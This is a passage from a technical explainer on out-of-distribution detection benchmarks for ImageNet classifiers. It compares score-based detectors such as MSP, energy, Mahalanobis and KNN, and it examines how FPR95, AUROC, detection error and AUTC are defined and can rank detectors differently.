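# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet: test sets, averages, detection error and fair comparison

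## What does an out-of-distribution benchmark on ImageNet test?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories a classifier learned from its training data. For images, the usual dataset is ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A detector gives each image a score and rejects the image if the score is too low. A benchmark counts how often the detector wrongly rejects familiar images or accepts unfamiliar ones. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the name of the task to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

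ImageNet-1K has a class for daisies but none for dandelions. Given a photograph of a dandelion, an ImageNet classifier still outputs 1,000 class probabilities that add up to one, and the top probability is often much higher than the rest. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit received an average probability of 91%. The top probability is therefore useless as a literal measure of confidence, but it can still be used to compare images, because it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, even when both are high. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in 10 classes, pictures of scenes from outside the set got an average top probability of 72%, yet a random CIFAR-10 image got a higher top probability than a random scene 95% of the time.

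### From an image to a score

An in-distribution (ID) image shows at least one of the training classes, while an OOD image shows none of them, not even in the background. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define one distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability mass lies where the other has almost none. Their example is a photograph of a car compared with a collection of animal images. Nobody can compute those masses for photographs, so benchmark builders rely on labels and choose images whose labels are not among the 1,000 training classes.

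A network such as ResNet-50, a convolutional network that most studies in this field use, turns an image into a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers just before its last layer. These are the penultimate features. The last layer then computes one number per class, the logit $z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ from any of these quantities. It accepts the image as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. A detector is post-hoc if it works on an already trained network (the backbone) without changing the weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *OpenOOD* that such detectors plug into existing systems and work with any architecture and training procedure. Their performance may still vary from one network to another.

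The threshold has to be set using ID images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes a deployed classifier as receiving a mixed stream of ID and OOD images, where nobody knows what share is OOD or what the OOD images will look like.

### The protocol, step by step

1. Take a trained classifier. For ImageNet-1K this usually means downloading one.
2. Score the ImageNet validation images, which the network did not train on. Zhang and colleagues score 45,000 of the 50,000 and keep 5,000 aside for choosing a detector's adjustable constants.
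3. Set $\lambda$ so that 95% of those images pass. With 45,000 images, 2,250 familiar photographs end up on the wrong side by construction.
4. Score an outside image set with the same detector and count the share that passes. This is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95.
5. Repeat for the other outside sets and take the mean.

*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) set the pattern with four outside sets: plants, two collections of scenes, and textures. The simplest detector, which uses the top probability as its score, let through 63.69% of the plants, 79.98% and 81.44% of the scenes, and 82.73% of the textures. The mean is 76.96%, with each set weighted equally even though the texture set has 5,640 images and the others have 10,000 each. A detector that scored images at random would have let through 95%, so this one did better than chance, but not by enough to be reliable.

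Many papers also report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Yang and colleagues count ID images as positives, while Zhang and colleagues, in the next version of the same benchmark, count OOD images as positives. This choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC. Every FPR95 figure here treats ID images as positives, so it is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted.

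The number from step 5 describes one detector on one backbone, but papers tend to report it in a row labeled with only the detector's name.

### Detectors that read the output layer

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is simply the top probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit, which skips the softmax step. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, adds up the evidence for all classes:

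$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_c z_c \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of the last expression, and the general formula has a temperature constant, here set to 1. Flipping the sign makes ID images score higher.) A single identity, which Liu and colleagues derive, ties the three together:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

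So MSP comes from subtracting one useful score from another. The subtraction cancels the overall size of the logits, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of detectors for plant diseases, gives the same reason for preferring energy. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two images and a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image got a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number got 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity above, the maximum logits must have been almost the same as the energy scores, so the maximum logit would have separated this pair just as well. The maximum logit and the energy score differ much only when probability spreads over many classes, and with 1,000 classes they can differ by at most log 1,000, about 6.9.

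Two images are weak evidence. The energy score reduced that kind of classifier's mean FPR95 over six out-of-distribution test sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. The reduction was much smaller on Huang and Li's ImageNet classifier, from 76.96% to 71.03%.

The energy score and the maximum logit also have a theoretical weakness, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes both scores but not the probabilities or the training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training raises the energy score of training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. Their argument covers only training images. The size of the logits for unfamiliar images has to be measured, and it may well depend on how the network was trained.

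### Detectors that read the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went one layer down. They average the penultimate features of the training images in each class to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

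$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c d_c(h), \qquad d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the features vary little. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance.

The name refers to more than one detector. The full method of Lee and colleagues also reads earlier layers and adds a small perturbation to the input. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers as the outside set, the plain version above rejected 54.51% of the OOD images at 95% true positive rate, and the full version rejected 96.42%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, however, Zhang and colleagues found that using more layers made detection worse. On their harder outside sets (near-OOD, those closer to the training classes), the plain version reached an AUROC of 55.44%,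 and a version that combines several layers reached 49.67%, about the same as chance.

A repair came from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features at once, ignoring the classes, and compare the two distances:

$$S_{\text{rel}} = -\min_c \left[ d_c(h) - d_0(h) \right]$$

Here $d_0$ is the distance to the centre of that single background Gaussian, measured with its own covariance. Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the best class explains the features than the background Gaussian does, so whatever makes an image unusual under both cancels out. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the change raised near-OOD AUROC on ResNet-50 from 55.44% to 76.99%. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) identifies another problem, which is that the length of the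 feature vector varies between images in a way the Gaussian assumption does not allow for, and proposes normalising the features.

The k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) drops the Gaussian assumption. It rescales feature vectors to length one, finds the $k$-th closest training image and uses the distance:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat h = h / \lVert h \rVert$$

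The price is that the detector has to keep a store of training features and search it for every new image.

### Six more detectors

Later comparisons on ImageNet bring in a further group, which mostly change something inside the network before computing a familiar score.

ODIN uses the softmax output after dividing the logits by a temperature and slightly changing the pixels to raise the top probability. ReAct caps unusually large values in the penultimate features and computes the logits from the result. ASH removes a large portion of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. SCALE keeps all of an image's penultimate features and multiplies them by a single factor, which depends on how concentrated the activation is in the largest features. Researchers typically combine ReAct, ASH and SCALE with the energy score. ViM uses both features and logits. It measures how much of the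 feature vector lies outside the main directions in which training features vary, and treats this amount as an extra logit for "none of the above". GRAM computes correlations between the channels of each layer (Gram matrices), in both shallow and deep layers, and checks for abnormal values.

The last column of the table lists the constants that Krumpl and colleagues tuned in their comparison of 21 detectors.

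| Detector | What it reads | Constants tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | softmax output | none |
| Maximum logit, energy | logits | none |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis | penultimate features | none |
| KNN | penultimate features | $k$, from 50 to 1,000 |
| ODIN | softmax output, and gradients at the pixels | temperature, size of the nudge |
| ReAct | penultimate features, then logits | percentile for the cap |
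| ASH, SCALE | late activations, then logits | percentile |
| ViM | penultimate features and logits | none |
| GRAM | shallow to deep layers | none |

All of these can run on a network trained only on labelled images. Li and colleagues survey a newer family of methods built on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. These methods compare an image with the names of the classes, and some also use names of things outside the training classes.

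### Why the field moved from CIFAR to ImageNet

For years researchers tested most detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels. The classes of CIFAR-10, such as aeroplane and frog, have little in common, so a good classifier rarely confuses them. ImageNet-1K has many classes that look alike. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the classifier spreads its probability over several similar classes, so an ordinary ImageNet photograph can get a low top probability, and be treated as unfamiliar by MSP, merely because its exact class is hard to determine.

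Their remedy was the maximum logit. It barely helped on small images, raising mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.08% to 90.22%. With an ImageNet classifier, it raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on textures, from 79% to 83% on one set of scenes and from 75% to 77% on another. The gains of more than ten points that Hendrycks and colleagues highlight for individual sets came from a scene classifier rather than the ImageNet one. The gains also varied when Zhang and colleagues later tested ResNet-50. The maximum logit beat MSP by about four points on the easier outside sets and by less than half a point on the harder ones.

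Huang and Li tested the effect of the number of classes directly. They drew random subsets of ImageNet classes, took 700 training images per class, trained a ResNet on each subset and measured MSP. Mean FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. On the plant images alone, it rose from 21.02% to 63.36%. The classifier with 1,000 classes had twenty times as many training images, so a lack of data does not explain its higher FPR95. The account of spreading probability fits these results well. To keep 95% of the ID images, the threshold has to drop far enough to admit those with a low top probability, and the lower threshold also admits OOD images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Huang and Li with the first demonstration of this decline, though Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported two years earlier that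 MSP scales badly.

The ranking of the detectors also changes with 1,000 classes. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, KNN had the best near-OOD AUROC of all post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, at 90.64%, but on ImageNet-1K it reached 71.10%, below plain MSP at 76.02%. ASH was well behind MSP on CIFAR-10, at 75.27%, but came first on ImageNet-1K, at 78.17%. The two benchmarks also differ in their outside sets and their networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The larger network is not the whole explanation, though, because the same study tested a ResNet-18 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and ASH again led the post-hoc detectors on the easier sets, with 93.90% against 78.49% on CIFAR-10.

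MOS, the detector that Huang and Li proposed, is not post-hoc because it retrains the last layer. It sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, each with an extra category called "others", and rejects an image that is assigned to "others" in every group. In Huang and Li's own test, MOS had a mean AUROC of 90.11%, against 79.29% for MSP. On the ResNet-50 of Zhang and colleagues, it did worse than MSP, with 82.75% against 85.23% on the easier sets and 72.85% against 76.02% on the harder ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different backbones and mostly different outside images.

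Training a CIFAR network takes little computing power, and Zhang and colleagues trained three for each method and reported the spread. For ImageNet-1K, they evaluated post-hoc detectors on pretrained networks and reported a single figure per architecture. Any peculiarity of one of these networks affects the score of every detector that runs on it.

### Shifted images and wrong answers

An OOD detection benchmark tests whether a detector can tell if an image shows a known class. OOD generalisation is about whether a classifier can handle a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a blurred photo of a dog or a cartoon dog. The two are often confused because they share an abbreviation. By the definition above, a blurred photo of a dog is ID, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake.

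Detectors often mistake altered or unfamiliar-looking images of ImageNet classes for OOD images. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and freshly collected images of these classes to the ID set and kept the OOD set unchanged. The near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ResNet-50 fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors lost more than ten points. They want detectors to accept such images because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. An operator might reasonably disagree, since it can be useful to reject images that the network would misclassify, and the classifier's accuracy was only 54.35% on the enlarged ID set, against 76.18% on the ordinary validation images.

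Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting misclassified images as a separate task from OOD detection from the start, and only some detectors do both. Across 56 differently trained ResNet-50 networks, Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.70%. Much of what MSP picks up is difficulty in choosing a label. For GRAM, the two figures were 89.67% and 89.66%, and its AUROC for separating correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones was 50.03%, which is about chance level.

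## What is detection error, and what does it add to other measures?

Detection error is the average of the share of ID images that a detector rejects and the share of OOD images that it accepts. Papers often report it beside FPR95 and AUROC, but with the threshold at 95% TPR it adds no information to FPR95, because it equals half of FPR95 plus 2.5 percentage points. Several papers instead use the name for the lowest error at any threshold, which can rank detectors differently from FPR95.

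### The counts behind every measure

At a threshold $\lambda$, each test image falls into one of four groups:

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ID image | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| OOD image | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Most measures start from two rates:

$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

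FPR95 is the value of $\text{FPR}(\lambda)$ at the threshold where $\text{TPR}(\lambda) = 0.95$. Lowering the threshold lets in more images of both kinds, so the two rates rise together from 0 to 1. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR} \; d\,\text{FPR} = P\left[S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\right]$$

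In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed the measures in use and found no work that omitted AUROC. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still called FPR95 and AUROC the two most widely used measures.

TPR depends only on the ID images and FPR only on the OOD images. It therefore makes no difference to FPR95 or AUROC, apart from noise, how many images of each kind the test contains. It does matter for AUPR, the area under a curve of precision against recall. AUPR-In uses the share of accepted images that are really ID as its precision, and AUPR-Out uses the share of rejected images that are really OOD:

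$$\text{AUPR-In:}\quad \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \text{ against } \text{TPR} \qquad\qquad \text{AUPR-Out:}\quad \frac{TN}{TN+FN} \text{ against } 1-\text{FPR}$$

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) ran MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 ID test images and two different outside sets. The first was iSUN, with 8,925 images, and the second merged iSUN with four more sets, for about 49,000 images. MSP separated ID from outside images about equally well in both tests, with an FPR95 of 36.7% on the first and 36.1% on the second, and an AUROC of 92.8% and 92.9%. Because the mixture of ID and outside images changed, AUPR-In fell from 92.6% to 73.3% and AUPR-Out rose from 91.1% to 98.1%.

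*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, warns that such imbalances make AUPR hard to interpret. The imbalances are large on ImageNet too. With 45,000 validation images and 5,640 texture images, a detector that scored images at random would have an AUPR-In of about 89%.

### Detection error at 95% TPR

The fixed-threshold definition comes from the ODIN paper, where Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call it the probability of misclassification when TPR is 95% and half the test images are OOD:

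$$P_e = 0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR} = 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times \text{FPR95} = 0.025 + 0.5 \times \text{FPR95}$$

The first term is the same for every detector, so sorting by detection error gives the same order as sorting by FPR95. Detection error ranges from 2.5%, when a detector catches every OOD image, to 52.5%, when it catches none. Differences between detectors are half as large as they are in FPR95, so detectors with an FPR95 of 40% and 30% have detection errors of 22.5% and 17.5%.

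Relative improvements also look smaller in detection error than in FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet images as the out-of-distribution set. Switching from MSP to ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, about an eighth of its original value, and detection error from 19.9% to 4.7%, about a quarter.

Published numbers follow the formula closely. The table compares the formula with three results from Liang and colleagues and three from *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay, 2020). The last three are for MSP on classifiers of handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the outside set.

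| Result | FPR95 | 2.5 + half of FPR95 | Reported detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, MSP, resized TinyImageNet | 40.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Same paper, ODIN, uniform noise | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Same paper, MSP on a CIFAR-100 network, Gaussian noise | 99.2 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Abdelzad and colleagues, first network | 10.24 | 7.62 | 7.61 |
| Same paper, second network | 7.47 | 6.24 | 6.225 |
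| Same paper, fourth network | 7.57 | 6.29 | 6.18 |

In the last two rows, the network with the higher FPR95 has the lower detection error, probably because no available threshold gave a TPR of exactly 95%. The reported figures imply that the second network accepted 95.02% of the ID images and the fourth 95.21%. A difference that small can reverse the order of two nearly tied detectors, and it doesn't show which is better.

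### Detection error at the best threshold

In the same year as the ODIN paper, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, reported a "detection accuracy", defined as one minus the smallest error over all possible thresholds. DeVries and Taylor reported that smallest error directly and called it detection error. Both papers again assume that half the images are OOD. Since $0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR}$ equals $0.5 - 0.5\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$, the error is smallest where the difference between the two rates is largest:

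$$\min_\lambda \left\{ 0.5\,[1-\text{TPR}(\lambda)] + 0.5\,\text{FPR}(\lambda) \right\} = \frac{1 - \max_\lambda \left[\text{TPR}(\lambda)-\text{FPR}(\lambda)\right]}{2}$$

On the ROC plot, the difference between TPR and FPR is the height of the curve above the diagonal, and its maximum is Youden's index. Best-threshold detection error ranges from 0% to 50%, because rejecting every input gives an error of 50%. It can never exceed the error at 95% TPR, because it is the minimum over all thresholds, including that one.

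Both definitions remain in use. Abdelzad and colleagues used the fixed threshold, while *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) used the minimum. Some papers also use "detection accuracy" to mean the share of OOD images a detector catches, as Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

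Comparing detection errors across papers can mislead because papers define the measure differently. Liang and colleagues and DeVries and Taylor both ran MSP on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with resized TinyImageNet as the outside set. Liang and colleagues report a detection error of 22.9%, and DeVries and Taylor report 12.8%. Yet DeVries and Taylor's networks had a slightly worse FPR95, at 44.9% compared with 40.8%, and their detection error would have been about 25% by Liang and colleagues' definition. When a paper does not give its definition, a value clearly below 2.5% rules out the one Liang and colleagues used. DeVries and Taylor report several such values, the lowest being 0.9%.

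The best-threshold version does add information to FPR95, because the two can rank models differently. On the same outside set, MSP had an FPR95 of 44.9% on DeVries and Taylor's DenseNet and 41.0% on their Wide ResNet, so the Wide ResNet did better. But the DenseNet had the lower best-threshold error, at 12.8% compared with 14.3%, and the higher AUROC, at 93.2% compared with 91.0%.

A drawback of best-threshold error is that finding the best threshold requires OOD images. FPR95 sets its threshold from ID images alone and uses OOD images only to measure how well that threshold works. Best-threshold error uses OOD images for both steps and sets a separate threshold for each OOD test set, which complicates averaging, as discussed in a later section. DeVries and Taylor acknowledge this by calling it the best-case scenario. When no OOD examples are available, they suggest using the threshold that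 best separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones.

They tested the substitute with CIFAR-10 classifiers and the merged outside set. On the DenseNet, the error for MSP rose only slightly, from 11.6% with the ideal threshold to 11.8% with the one an operator could have chosen. The error for their own detector, which uses a confidence value that the network learns to output, rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, making it worse than MSP. On the other two architectures, their detector still had the lower error, but by a smaller margin.

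### How AUROC and FPR95 can disagree

AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve, while FPR95 uses a single point near one end of it. Suppose a test has 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. The threshold for FPR95 then accepts 19 of the 20 ID images.

Detector A scores all 10 OOD images above two of the 20 ID images and below the other 18, so its AUROC is 90%. But a threshold that rejects only one ID image accepts every OOD image.

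With detector B, six of the OOD images score below all 20 ID images, and the other four each score higher than 12 of the ID images. AUROC is $(6 \times 20 + 4 \times 8)/200$, or 76%, yet only four OOD images score above the threshold.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 76% | A |
| FPR95 | 100% | 40% | B |
| Detection error | 52.5% | 22.5% | B |
| Best-threshold detection error | 5% | 20% | A |

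An operator who can tolerate rejecting 10% of familiar images should choose A, because it then makes no other mistakes, but A is useless to an operator who can reject at most 5%.

Real results can look like detector A. In the Gaussian noise row of the earlier table, MSP had an FPR95 of 99.2%, worse than the 95% expected from random scores, but its AUROC was 84.3%. On resized TinyImageNet, the same network had an FPR95 of 79.2% and an AUROC of 72.2%. Noise was therefore easier to detect than TinyImageNet by AUROC but harder by FPR95. The noise images probably all received similar scores, slightly higher than those of the least typical ID images but lower than those of most other ID images.

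Which of two detectors ranks higher can also depend on the measure. In the paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector, Lee and colleagues compared MSP and ODIN on a ResNet trained on house numbers. On all three outside sets they used, ODIN was better by FPR95 but worse by AUROC and detection accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as the outside set, FPR95 was 20.2% for ODIN and 21.7% for MSP, while AUROC was 92.1% for ODIN and 92.9% for MSP. These gaps are small, but papers in this field often claim progress based on gaps of that size.

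On ImageNet, which backbone looks best can depend on the measure. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tested pretrained ImageNet-1K classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from 200 classes outside ImageNet-1K. With MSP, DPN-98 had the best AUROC and AUPR, but ResNet-101 had the best FPR95. With ODIN, ResNet-152 had the best AUROC (82.18%), VGG-16 the best AUPR (60.25%) and a ResNeXt-101 the best FPR95 (76.93%). These ODIN results also differed in temperature and in how strongly ODIN altered the pixels, so architecture only partly explains them.

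The measures often agree. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, much the same few detectors won on the simpler kinds of anomaly, whether judged by AUROC, FPR95 or how quickly they reacted. Where the winners differ, *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends first deciding which of the three measures matters for the application.

### What if OOD images are rare?

The two halves in the formula for detection error stand for an assumption that half of all inputs are OOD. If the share is $\pi$ instead, the proportion of all inputs that the detector gets wrong is

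$$\text{total error} = (1-\pi)(1-\text{TPR}) + \pi\,\text{FPR}$$

If half of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 40% wrongly rejects 250 ID images and wrongly accepts 2,000 OOD images, so total error is 22.5%. If only 1% are OOD, it wrongly rejects 495 ID images and wrongly accepts 40 OOD images, so total error is about 5.4%. Total error falls, even though the detector is no better, because most of the inputs are now ID images, which it gets wrong only 5% of the time.

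The lower figure also doesn't mean that the detector is worth using. Accepting every image without it would produce just 100 mistakes, a total error of 1%. Of the 555 images that the detector rejects, only 60 are OOD, or about one in nine. Using it is worthwhile only if accepting an OOD image does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting an ID one. That may well be true in medicine. *OpenMIBOOD* notes that clinical models mostly meet ID images, and that developers might therefore prioritize sensitivity to the rare OOD ones.

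At a fixed TPR of 95%, changing $\pi$ never changes the order of detectors, though it can make the differences tiny. With 1% OOD inputs, for example, lowering FPR95 from 40% to 30% reduces total error by 0.1 percentage points. If each detector instead uses the threshold that minimizes its error, that threshold depends on $\pi$, and the ranking can too. When half the inputs are OOD, detector A above has an error of 5% and B has an error of 20%. When 1% are OOD, A's lowest error is 1%, which it reaches by accepting everything, while B can reject six of the ten OOD images without rejecting any ID images, for an error of 0.4%.

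AUROC doesn't depend on the share of inputs that are OOD. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts this as an advantage, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection for graphs, objects that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. These positions are compatible, because ignoring the share makes AUROC suitable for comparing detectors across test sets of different sizes but also means that an operator can't use it to estimate how many rejections will be false alarms.

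### Which class is positive?

Many papers treat OOD images as positives because the detector is meant to find them. The true positive rate is then the share of OOD images detected, and FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged as OOD at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images.

The two versions of FPR95 come from different points on the same ROC curve, so one can't be calculated from the other without the rest of the curve. With ID images as positives, FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when 95% of ID images pass. With OOD images as positives, it is the share of ID images that fail when only 5% of OOD images pass. The two values can differ widely, as they do for detectors A and B. To catch at least 95% of ten OOD images, a detector must catch all ten. At that point A wrongly rejects two of its 20 ID images and B wrongly rejects 12, so the swapped FPR95 is 10% for A and 60% for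 B, compared with an ordinary FPR95 of 100% and 40%.

Best-threshold detection error and AUROC are the same whichever class is treated as positive. Detection error at 95% TPR changes because it depends on FPR95. AUPR also changes, so tables of AUPR values should be labeled with the positive class.

Papers have differed for years on whether ID or OOD images count as positives. Liang and colleagues, DeVries and Taylor, and Abdelzad and colleagues treat ID images as positives. Srivastava and colleagues treat OOD images as positives, so their FPR95 of 76.93% is the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs rejected. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) keep ID images as positives but also report the share of ID images rejected. They call it FNR95 and explain that an earlier paper had called it FPR95. Recent papers still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability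 with Refinement and Calibration* counts ID samples as positives, while *MorphSNN* (2026) counts OOD samples. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers never state their choice.

The conventions also differ in the data needed to set the threshold. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images requires only ID images and stays the same for every OOD set. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD images requires those OOD images and changes with each set. This is a good reason to treat ID images as positives in a benchmark that averages over several OOD sets.

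### Proposed replacements

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make two criticisms of the standard measures. One is that benchmarks often treat each pairing of ID and OOD data as a separate problem with its own threshold, whereas a deployed detector has just one. They recommend fixing a single threshold in advance, using either ID data or a separate OOD set kept out of the final test, and reporting both error rates at that threshold. The usual ImageNet protocol already fixes its threshold in advance, at 95% TPR on the validation images, but best-threshold error and the swapped FPR95 do not.

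Using a separate OOD set to choose the threshold can mean rejecting more ID images. In their example with CIFAR-10 classifiers, setting ODIN's threshold on CIFAR-100 instead of at 95% TPR reduced the share of house numbers it accepted from 50.92% to 17.00%, but raised the share of ID images it rejected from 5% to 19.56%. A different validation set would have produced a different trade-off, and none can represent all unfamiliar images. Magesh and colleagues explain that a detector can come with a statistical guarantee on how often it rejects ID images, but nobody can guarantee how many OOD images it will catch without knowing something about them beforehand. In the formula for detection error, therefore, only the 2.5% from rejected ID images can be guaranteed in advance.

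The other complaint is that AUROC and FPR95 measure how much the scores of ID and OOD images overlap, but not how far apart they are. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the groups and the other leaves hardly any. A slightly misplaced threshold would then cause many errors with the second detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They scale scores from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning most likely OOD, plot the two error rates against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves, so a lower AUTC is better.

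For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the curve of wrongly rejected ID images equals the mean score of the ID images. The other area equals one minus the mean score of the OOD images. Writing $u$ for the score, AUTC reduces to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar u_{\text{ID}} - \bar u_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

AUTC depends only on the distance between the average ID and OOD scores, and that distance depends on the scale. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) starts from the fact that some transformations of a score leave AUROC and FPR at a fixed TPR unchanged. Any strictly increasing transformation does this, but it can change AUTC. If all ID images score 0.2 and all OOD images 0.6, AUTC is 0.30. Squaring the scores raises AUTC to 0.34, even though squaring the threshold too would leave every decision unchanged. Energy scores and Mahalanobis distances have no natural range from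 0 to 1, so a comparison on ImageNet would depend partly on how each detector's scores were rescaled to that range.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and add that AUTC rewards extreme scores over well-calibrated ones and weights both kinds of mistake equally. In their own results with TinyImageNet as the outside set, SNGP, a classifier with a Gaussian process as its output layer, had a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN, 26.42% against 33.57%. At 95% TPR, however, SNGP accepted 14.11% of the OOD images and ODIN only 4.30%. AUTC has had some use since, and *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, discusses it alongside AUROC and FPR95. As a supplement, AUTC gives a rough idea of how much the choice of threshold will matter, but it is a poor basis for ranking detectors whose scores have different scales.

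Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should reject any image that the classifier gets wrong, including misclassified photographs of known classes. This change reversed the ranking of MSP and GradNorm, a detector based on gradients, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the usual four outside sets. On mean FPR95, MSP was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when every validation image counted as ID, and 16.55% better when only correctly classified ones did. Removing the misclassified images, which tend to have a low top probability, raises the threshold for MSP.

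This measure is sensible for someone who wants to avoid wrong answers of every kind, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise brings OOD detection and the detection of misclassified images into one framework. But it measures something different from the benchmark, and would penalise a detector such as GRAM, which can't tell misclassified images from correctly classified ones. Removing the misclassified images from the test, as in the comparison with GradNorm, is also a problem, because each network then gets its own set of ID images, and a less accurate network is tested on fewer and easier ones.

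## Which image sets stand in for the unknown, and are they really outside ImageNet?

Nobody can draw a random sample of everything that ImageNet leaves out, so benchmark builders have to find existing images that show none of its classes. This is hard because the 1,000 classes include plates, poles, hay and the seashore, which appear in photographs of many other things. Researchers who checked the popular test sets image by image found that, in some sets, more than half of the images contained ImageNet classes.

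### Sets chosen by category

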